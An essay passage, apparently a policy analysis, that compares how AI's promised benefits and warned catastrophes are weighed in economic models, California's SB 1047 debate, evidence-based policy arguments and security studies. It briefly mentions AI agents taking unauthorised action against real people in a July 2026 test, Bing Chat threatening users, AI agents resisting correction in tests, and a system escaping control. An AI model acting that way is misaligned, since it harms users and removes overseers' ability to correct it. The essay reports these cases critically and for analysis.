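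Jones treats the certain death of 800 million people and a 10 percent chance that all 8 billion die as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, because extinction would also destroy everything humanity has built and prevent anything it might still do. He acknowledges that this view would lower the limits.

He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, which his own figures suggest could be worth a great deal. He values a 40-year-old's remaining life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a newer paper of his on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

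In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and in the corrected version, some pausing was best in certain cases. The correction is a reason to be wary of basing a policy on any single result from such a model.

### Surgery on everyone at once

Nick Bostrom makes a case for moving fairly quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

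He counts only people who are alive now, and asks what would give them the longest lives. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

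This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The formula assigns a probability to the warning but treats the promise as certain, since everyone who survives the launch gets the 1,400 years. However large the promised benefit is, it should also be weighted by its probability. If a safe launch had a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing such long lives and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the limit would fall from 97 to 25 percent. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would fall to 3 percent.

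Bostrom then lets developers wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of extinction, but some people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these waiting times, which depend on the initial risk and how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
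|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress means that a short wait is enough. The longest waits come in between.

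However, the table overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gets an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that a constant 2.5 percent of people die each year, or about 200 million. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people die in old age, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his model implies.

If we put the actual rate of 0.75 percent into his formula, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months when the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The wait would be somewhat shorter if we allowed for the death rate of today's population rising as it ages. With an initial risk of 5 percent, launching at once would still be best.

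The best wait also depends on other assumptions. In that same case, Bostrom finds that it rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If each extra year of life also adds less value than the last, the best wait is about 13 months.

He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. But his model assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, whereas a dangerous system might do harm during testing. The plan also works only if a developer is far enough ahead to pause, and he thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead.

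Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. These dangers are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them, so they are as speculative as many of the warnings he answers.

### Ten million years of patience

Bostrom (2003) had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* by counting a different group of people, everyone who could live if humanity settled the galaxies around our own. By his most cautious estimate, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling them.

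He took this as an argument for caution rather than extreme haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, then raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points in the calculation above.

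Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 paper develops that view and defers the question of future generations. Readers challenged him online. One objected that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and might have wiped out humanity long ago. Bostrom replied to the challenges that he would not endorse the view as a complete account of what matters.

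The comparison with surgery fits individuals much better than it fits humanity. Every person alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, but humanity can continue without one. Jonas wanted to protect humanity as a whole, while Bostrom's recent paper is about the people alive now, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

Concern for future people doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model, if AI halves death rates for every later generation, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent. This happens because his planner must adopt AI now or never. If people could wait and adopt a safer version later, future generations could still live longer without the initial risk.

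The results in both of Bostrom's papers depend on an enormous imagined benefit. Trillions of future lives make a tiny reduction in risk seem worth almost any delay, and 1,400-year lives make an enormous risk seem acceptable. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström distrusts both kinds of reasoning as a guide to policy. He wrote in a 2016 book that he would be very uneasy if politicians took one of Bostrom's calculations about future generations literally, and he now says the same, more strongly, about the 2026 paper.

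### Who takes the risk and who gets the reward

A delay would be hardest on people close to death. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour speed. Bostrom responds to the objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

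Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so people in the poorest countries should be willing to take larger risks for growth.

But both arguments assume that the worst off would get the benefits. In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Bostrom says the people who launch superintelligence might profit disproportionately, but he sets that question aside. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, whereas a cure might reach only those who could pay for it. A poor farmer might reasonably accept some danger for a 55-fold rise in income, but has no reason to accept it if the gains go to shareholders instead.

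The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Better safety methods might not reduce the overall danger, because these actors could respond by launching AGI sooner.

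Häggström thinks the most important omission in Bostrom's paper is consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of his calculations, but it doesn't give any developer the right to act on them.

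People with fatal illnesses haven't consented to a delay either. But a delay leaves them with the illness they already had, while a launch would expose billions of healthy people to a new danger. This difference ordinarily matters in medicine, where researchers need the consent of everyone on whom they test a new drug, even when other patients will die in the time it takes to find volunteers.

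## Are promises and warnings held to the same standard of proof?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that it is reasonably safe and that it works. AI policy has no such rule, so each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other when a government considers adopting or dropping a policy. Since 2024, much of the argument has been about the phrase "evidence-based policy", which became prominent during a dispute over a California bill.

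### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist" and called its requirements the bare minimum.

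Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a Californian law on AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by use, so it would apply strict rules to a large model doing trivial work but not to a small, dangerous one.

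Newsom gave no evidence for his own claims that smaller models might prove as dangerous as large ones and that the bill might curtail innovation that serves the public good. He did mention that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which shows how much the state could lose, but not that this bill would have driven any of them away. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said more bluntly that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

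In a reply published by California Senate District 11, Wiener denied that his bill lacked an empirical basis. He pointed out that leading AI experts had helped to write it and that the companies acknowledged the risks. Both points are appeals to authority, so they don't supply the measurements Newsom had asked for.

### Who asks for evidence of the benefits?

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, argued for a stricter test in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wanted governments to write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He had some evidence that past fears were exaggerated. Many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He also saw no meaningful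 sign that deepfakes had skewed the 2024 presidential election.

He did not apply the same test to the benefits. He listed cars that drive more safely than people, computers that diagnose better than doctors and "countless advances" elsewhere, but named no study for any of them. He also did not ask about marginal benefit, such as how much healthier patients become when doctors use AI. He went from this list to suggesting that the best policy might be to "invest aggressively" in AI. Fortune (2024) quoted him admitting that, as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias". His complaint that the risks were still hypothetical is also weaker now, since AI agents took unauthorised action against real people in the July 2026 test.

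Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen academics published a more moderate version of the demand. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also wanted more transparency from developers and an early-warning system for dangerous abilities. They hoped society would realise AI's benefits and share them widely, but set no standard for showing that the benefits would come.

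One of the seventeen, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, came closer to holding promises and warnings to the same standard. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that scientific evidence should determine "how to best foster innovation and mitigate risk". But evidence about how to foster innovation is different from evidence that the innovation will cure diseases or make people richer.

In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which had supported SB 1047, called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. It also said that major advances in AI "promise to provide breakthroughs in solving global challenges". It seems to have used "speculative" to mean that nobody had observed such catastrophes, because it contrasted these risks with the "concrete,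 common" harms of automated decisions. Few of the promised breakthroughs had happened by then either, but the committee did not call them speculative.

The committee described the evidence for the risks at length and did not use the word to dismiss them. Two months later, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, the committee treated promises and warnings alike, writing that an advanced model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic".

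Claims of benefit need checking too, as the May paper's examples show. Toronto used a program to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90 percent accuracy, yet beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe. Both figures can be true, because if the water is safe on nine days out of ten, a program that always predicts safe water is right 90 percent of the time but misses every unsafe day. The committee also cited a study of 47 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or prospects. The study argued that developers and users of such tools should have to show that the tools do no harm.

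Transformer noted in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could be catastrophic. They implied, and sometimes stated, that governments should not act on such risks until more was known.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful argument for keeping estimates of extinction risk out of policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a 10 percent chance of extinction must therefore be able to explain where the 10 percent came from. Narayanan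 and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Car insurers do this with past accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they compare. Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction from AI have tried comparing it to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. Neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

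Forecasters can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust from a forecaster with a good record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is hard to tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one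 never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

That number is so high partly because they assume the two people forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers if they collect enough questions about them. But the main objection remains, because a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods may still know nothing about superintelligence.

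Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. One reader asked how they could know that, given how unreliable they consider estimates of that risk. People can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still have to justify the direction, and in this essay they only promise to do so later.

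Tokson, a law professor, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that their principle about reasonable people would invalidate much of existing law. Tokson also thinks that each step towards extinction has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess, some systems pursue the wrong goals, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. A forecaster could estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Critics could then dispute each estimate separately, though the estimates would still be matters of judgement.

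Tokson overstates the expert support for his view. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, but the survey's median reached 10 percent on only one of three wordings of the question. He does treat benefits and harms alike when he says that regulation might be wrong if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms. But he then recommends choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. That rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so he abandons the comparison he had just proposed.

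### The same test for forecasts of growth

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's economic effects, which they consider easier to make and more meaningful. They are right about near-term forecasts, because statisticians publish productivity figures every quarter and forecasters can build a track record.

Forecasts of explosive growth have no similar cases to count. Unlike the extinction forecasts, they can draw on economic theory, but economists have tested that theory only in economies where people do most of the work. A good record of predicting next year's growth is little evidence that economists can predict what happens once machines do nearly all the work. Amodei's forecast for biology has weaker support because it starts from a rough guess, while Acemoglu's modest forecast has the strongest because it starts from measured savings.

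Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their principle applies only when a state restricts people. In a footnote, they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people who want to limit freedom must justify their numbers. A politician who uses a growth forecast to argue for leaving companies alone does not restrict anyone.

This reply works for a government that merely declines to act, but not for one that taxes people to buy computing power or overrides a state's law against discrimination by AI. Taxpayers and job applicants can reasonably reject a forecast of abundance, just as developers can reject a forecast of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice can be adapted to the promises by choosing policies that are worth having even if AI transforms very little. Faster approval of power lines would pass this test, because homes and factories need electricity too. The ten-year ban on state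 AI laws that Congress was considering in May 2025 would be much harder to defend.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave their own forecast in the essay "AI as Normal Technology", whose title later became the newsletter's name. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions because both treat AI as a superintelligent being. They expect AI to resemble electricity, with large effects that take decades because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. Events since then have supported this forecast in part. A large increase in AI-written code has led to only a modest rise in software releases, but AI has proved famous theorems sooner than most researchers expected.

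### Dangers that are hard to measure

Other researchers worry that a demand for strong proof favours whatever is easiest to measure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that developers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements and train a model not to make them, while subtler biases remain. Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

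Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The researchers who wrote them overwhelmingly stressed how well their systems performed and seldom mentioned users' rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues infer that the field will tend to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. If they are right, the promises have an advantage in any debate that relies on the existing evidence.

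They compare recent demands for more evidence with those of tobacco and fossil-fuel interests, and complain that Bommasani's paper did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the paper critically. But the tobacco industry disputed strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas evidence of AI catastrophes was thin in 2024, so people can ask for more of it in good faith.

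Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require reports, which will provide better evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one, its AI Security Institute.

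California also chose this approach after the veto. Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener's office cited the group's finding of growing evidence of severe risks in support of SB 53, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. MultiState (2025) describes the resulting law as largely about transparency. Casper and colleagues call the downside of mandatory model registration practically negligible, but they don't measure it. Casado also cited no study when he listed AI's benefits.

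In 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published a defence of strict scientific standards by a writer who fears that AI could kill everyone. The writer compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. This strictness makes science slow, but it lets people who started with very different beliefs accept the results. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to agree. The writer would still keep the standards, because relaxing them is more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI laws. But the writer sees "a serious chance" that the standards will get people killed, since AI is changing faster than scientists can study it.

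The essay's main example concerns a possible benefit of AI, faster programming. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When its staff tried to test tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. Slow science can therefore miss real gains as well as real dangers. The writer adds that "speculative" should not mean "obviously wrong", since Arrhenius was speculating too. A prediction of a cure can likewise be speculative without being obviously wrong.

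### Permission by default

Many opponents of early regulation start from a rule called permissionless innovation, a phrase the American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. Its supporters presume that a new technology will bring benefits. They would let people try it out without asking first, and anyone who wants to stop them would have to show that it will do serious harm.

The best case for this default doesn't depend on any particular promise. In 1990 nobody could have proved to an official what the World Wide Web would be good for. A rule requiring such proof might have blocked it, and nobody would have known what they had lost. People harmed by most new products can also sue, and legislators can change the law once they see what goes wrong. On its podcast, a16z argues for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, because rules on development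 are hard to define and discourage open-source releases. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy adds that heavy regulation could entrench large companies at the expense of start-ups.

Suppose a government could review 1,000 inventions for £1 million each, and doing so would stop one of them from causing £500 million of damage. The reviews would cost £1 billion, so it would be cheaper to skip them and compensate the victims. If the damage were £50 billion, the reviews would be well worth it. Allowing inventions by default works when harms are limited and people can learn from them. It is weakest against extinction, after which nobody could sue or change the law. Rules on use can also come too late if a system does harm while its developers are still testing it.

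### Scenarios and underwriters

Judging promises and warnings by the same standard requires a way to assess events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI catastrophes, based partly on American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened, but insurers could check which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

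Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write equally detailed scenarios about AI. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would repeat the exercise as they learned more. In the simplest version:

expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

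If underwriters expected a certain kind of cyberattack once in 50 years and put the damage at £10 billion, the expected loss would be £200 million a year. A government could compare that with the price of better defences.

The two teams should work independently, because vivid detail makes a story seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to curb both overreaction and complacency. But underwriters pricing an AI takeover would still be guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the resulting figures look more precise than they are. An insurer's loss figure also means little if humanity is extinct, so the method suits lesser catastrophes better.

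Carpenter and colleagues designed the method for harms, but governments could use it for benefits too. Before the British government published its figure of £47 billion a year, one team could have described which firms would use AI, for which tasks and by when. Another could have estimated how likely that was, and how much of the gain would have come without any new policy. A common standard might ask both sides for the following:

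| Requirement | Warning of extinction | Promise to end most disease |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of steps | How a system would escape control and then kill people everywhere | How discoveries would pass trials and reach patients |
| An independent estimate | Forecasters who did not write the scenario | Forecasters who do not sell the technology |
| An early sign, with a date | AI agents resist correction more often in tests | AI-designed drugs pass Phase 2 trials more often |
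| The effect of the policy | How much a delay would lower the risk | How many patients would get treatment sooner |

Some policies would still need more evidence than others. A legislature can require companies to report incidents based on a plausible scenario, because it can repeal the requirement a year later and the companies will have lost little but time. An international ban backed by force needs far stronger evidence. So does a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which could leave people unprotected even if the promised benefits never came.

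## Do critical security scholars examine both kinds of future evenly?

A ten-year ban on state AI laws and an international ban on advanced AI would both rest on a vision of the future. Critical security scholars know how to ask who put forward such a vision, who gains from it and what it lets a government do. Even treatment would mean asking this about promises as well as warnings. Judging by a small selection of their work, they question promises more often than one would expect of a field built around threats, but mostly promises about weapons. They pay far less attention to promises of cured diseases and material abundance, and few of the works test whether the promises or warnings are well founded.

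### Bloor's symmetry principle

An even treatment would follow a rule from the sociology of science. In his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, David Bloor argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause, a principle he called symmetry. A historian following this rule would ask how evidence, training and interests shaped both Galileo's belief that the Earth moves and his opponents' disbelief, rather than attributing his belief to his telescope and their disbelief to their religion.

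Scholars writing about AI often break this rule. A scholar who explains Yudkowsky's warnings by his donors, his social circle or old stories about the end of the world should also ask about Andreessen's investments, friends and hopes of salvation. Bloor also wanted sociologists to explain their own beliefs in the same way, a requirement he called reflexivity. For critics of AI, that would mean examining their own careers, grants and political hopes.

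Bloor set aside whether a belief was true while he looked for its causes, so treating two beliefs symmetrically does not imply that they are equally likely to be true. A study can follow his rule perfectly without helping a government judge whether AI will cure cancer or kill everyone. Some scholars do go on to judge whether a claim is true, and to be even they must also hold both sides to the same standard of evidence.

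### Venture capital and military AI

Critical security scholars have long studied business. Amoore's 2013 book followed techniques from commerce into border control. Hoijtink (2014), in *Risk, Commerce, Authority*, reviewed the politics of possibility while finishing a doctorate on how companies' involvement in security blurs the line between public and private power. But the companies Amoore studied sold ways to spot danger, so she was still studying feared events.

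In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz examines investors' hopes and explains why start-ups that sell AI to armies promise so much. A venture capital fund usually has 10 to 12 years to make its money, and about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. Every start-up therefore has to look like one of the few potential big winners, and to look more valuable each time it seeks new money, every 12 to 18 months.

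The fund's managers also take a yearly fee of 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value. At 2 percent, they earn $20 million a year on a portfolio valued at $1 billion. If excitement about military AI doubles the valuation, their fee also doubles, even if the companies have sold no more drones. Managers who make promises about military AI can therefore profit from them before anyone knows whether they are true.

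Schwarz argues that investors then try to change how armies buy. Armies buy slowly and under strict rules, partly because what they buy is used to kill people, but the funds want to move quickly. Investors lobby, press for new laws and tell stories about outsiders who will save a slow Pentagon. At an event held by Andreessen's firm, the American deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks agreed that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution. Other scholars had complained that counter-terrorism cut debate short and gave authority to whoever imagined the future, and Schwarz makes the same complaints about a promise rather than a threat.

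A year later, *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) added the idea of exceptional measures. To survive an invasion, Ukraine relaxed its rules for buying weapons. Its soldiers can earn points for what they destroy or kill, such as 40 for a tank and about a dozen for a Russian soldier, and exchange the points for weapons in an online market called Brave1. Schwarz worries that admirers now treat these wartime arrangements as a model for buying weapons in general, which would benefit investors.

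She also suggests that venture capital is itself a source of instability, but her evidence for this is thinner. By her own account, insecurity in Europe drove up military spending, which attracted the investors, so the investment was at least as much a result of war as a cause of it. She says little about whether the products work, except to call the British government's aim of making its army "10x more lethal" meaningless. She has a point, since it is unclear whether to count targets hit, enemy soldiers killed or the cost of each.

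### Salvation and doom in one collection

Some works examine hopes and fears about AI together. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on AI and war. In one, Schwarz sets Altman's forecast of "massive prosperity" beside Elon Musk's talk of human annihilation. She argues that people who claim to know how history ends gain power over what everyone else treats as urgent, whether they foresee salvation or doom. She traces such claims to Joachim of Fiore, a medieval theologian who read scripture as a history of progress through successive ages.

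This is close to what Bloor asked for, because it explains both beliefs in the same way. The explanation fits executives such as Altman and Musk better than the many academics who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and have nothing to sell. A belief can also have religious origins and still be true.

Hoijtink's essay is about a promise she considers largely immune to failure. Armies and companies treat Ukraine as a laboratory and say that constant experiment will bring progress. If a weapon fails, they can point to the lessons learned or to the next trial. Rumsfeld protected his claim about Iraq in much the same way, by finding a use for every empty result. But whether Hoijtink is right depends on how an army runs its trials. Drones can fail a test if officers decide beforehand how many misses would end the programme.

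In a summer 2025 essay on AI and empire, Raluca Csernatoni says that both claims and fears about the imminent arrival of AGI are speculative, lack robust scientific support and need more consensus. She treats the two sides alike, but she cites no study and does not distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of agreement. Since then, Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic. Neither shows that AGI is imminent, but anyone who repeats her verdict now would have to consider both.

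The other two essays come closer to testing a promise. Armies say that teams of people and machines will combine the strengths of both. Ingvild Bode responds by citing decades of research on automation, which found that people trust machines too readily, struggle to stay alert while watching them, and lose skills they no longer practise.

Jon Lindsay considers both the hope that AI will make war precise and rational and the fear that autonomous weapons won't follow the rules. He argues that as AI makes prediction easier, armies need more data and human judgement, because prediction depends on them. Anger, grief and vanity often shape soldiers' judgement. In the *Iliad*, Achilles refuses to fight because his commander has humiliated him, then slaughters unarmed men because his friend is dead. Lindsay expects AI to amplify such passions, so he thinks both the optimists and the sceptics focus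 on the wrong thing. His treatment is the most even in the collection, but it assumes that people still give the orders, so it doesn't cover the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Bombs, drugs and the alphabet

Many of these scholars now use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of a future reached through technology. Such pictures guide institutions in the present. *Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) reviews the idea's spread through security studies and introduces a set of new articles.

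One of those articles, *Apocalyptic imaginaries* (Baldus and Ferl, 2026), compares how states discuss military AI and nuclear weapons. It finds that states describe both either as a catastrophic risk or as indispensable to national survival. States also present both technologies as exceptional and as something people can control. Baldus and Ferl argue that these ideas lead diplomats towards managing risks and stopping the spread of weapons, and away from disarmament or outright bans.

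A state that calls its weapon both uniquely powerful and safely under control has a reason to keep it and to deny it to others. But the state may have wanted to keep the weapon all along and chosen its language afterwards. According to Biegon and colleagues, Baldus and Ferl worked from high-level official documents in two treaty systems. Such documents record what governments were willing to say in public, so it is hard to tell from them whether the language led to the policy or was chosen to justify it.

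Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, connect hope and fear more closely than anyone else here. In Plato's Greek, a *pharmakon* is a drug that can cure or poison. They argue that AI does both on a planetary scale and that regulators can't separate the cure from the poison. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. In their view, this turns unmeasurable uncertainty into categories that officials can administer, which creates a false sense of control. They would prefer rules that regulators and citizens keep revising together, and they see regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision, as a start.

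This approach treats promises and warnings alike, but gives a government little help in choosing between them. The definition of *pharmakon* that Braun and Zanotti quote includes the dose, and doctors find safe doses by measuring. Researchers in the Swedish screening trial took similar measurements when they counted the cancers found and the healthy women wrongly recalled. Braun and Zanotti's argument is stronger for extinction, since nobody can test that in a trial. They also trace the wish for certainty back to the Greek alphabet of the eighth century BCE, which is no easier to test than Andreessen's claim.

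### Two comparisons from outside the field

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, come closest to a symmetrical method. They took one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, stood for the warnings, and Andreessen's manifesto for the promises. The third text came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harms AI does now. They put the same four questions to each:

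- What kind of future does the text want?
- Who wins and loses, and which values matter?
- How does AI fit into the history of science and technology?
- Can people still change its course?

Including DAIR was a good decision because doing so subjects the critics of both promises and warnings to the same questions. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. Each describes a future that is bound to come unless readers accept its remedy, which is a global halt, free markets or community control.

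That conclusion stretches the word's meaning. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is making a conditional forecast because she thinks people can act. One text per camp is also a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

They propose judging AI policies by their results, with pilot schemes and frequent revision. This suits promises of better medicine more than warnings of extinction, because no one could revise a policy after extinction. They respond to this objection by pointing out that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but they concede that the comparison may fail if the first AI catastrophe is also the last.

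Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2026) is less even. His overview defines speculation about AI as predictions of both benefits and risks, but it concentrates on existential risk studies and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much research on AI risk. He treats techno-utopianism as one strand of that movement's ideology. This makes sense for Bostrom, who worries about extinction and hopes for lives of 1,400 years, but it fits Andreessen poorly, because he counts existential risk among his enemies' slogans.

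The table sets eight works side by side. The last two come from outside critical security studies.

| Work | Future it studies | What it asks | Does it test the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoore | Feared attacks and crimes | How do commercial methods let officials act on remote possibilities? | No, it studies political effects |
| Hobson and Corry | Human extinction | What could governments do in the name of protecting humanity? | No, it studies political effects |
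| Schwarz on venture capital | Promises about military AI | How do investors change what armies buy and value? | Hardly, it studies political effects |
| Baldus and Ferl | Weapons as catastrophe and as protection | How do these pictures shape arms control? | No, it studies political effects |
| Csernatoni and colleagues | Both, mainly in war | Who gains power from stories about AI? | Two of the five essays partly do |
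| Braun and Zanotti | AI as cure and poison | Why do regulators think they can control AI? | No, it doubts that anyone can separate the two |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Extinction, abundance and present harms | What does each camp assume? | No, it compares assumptions |
| Grba | Mainly existential risk | What makes speculation about AI harmful? | It disputes claims as well as effects |

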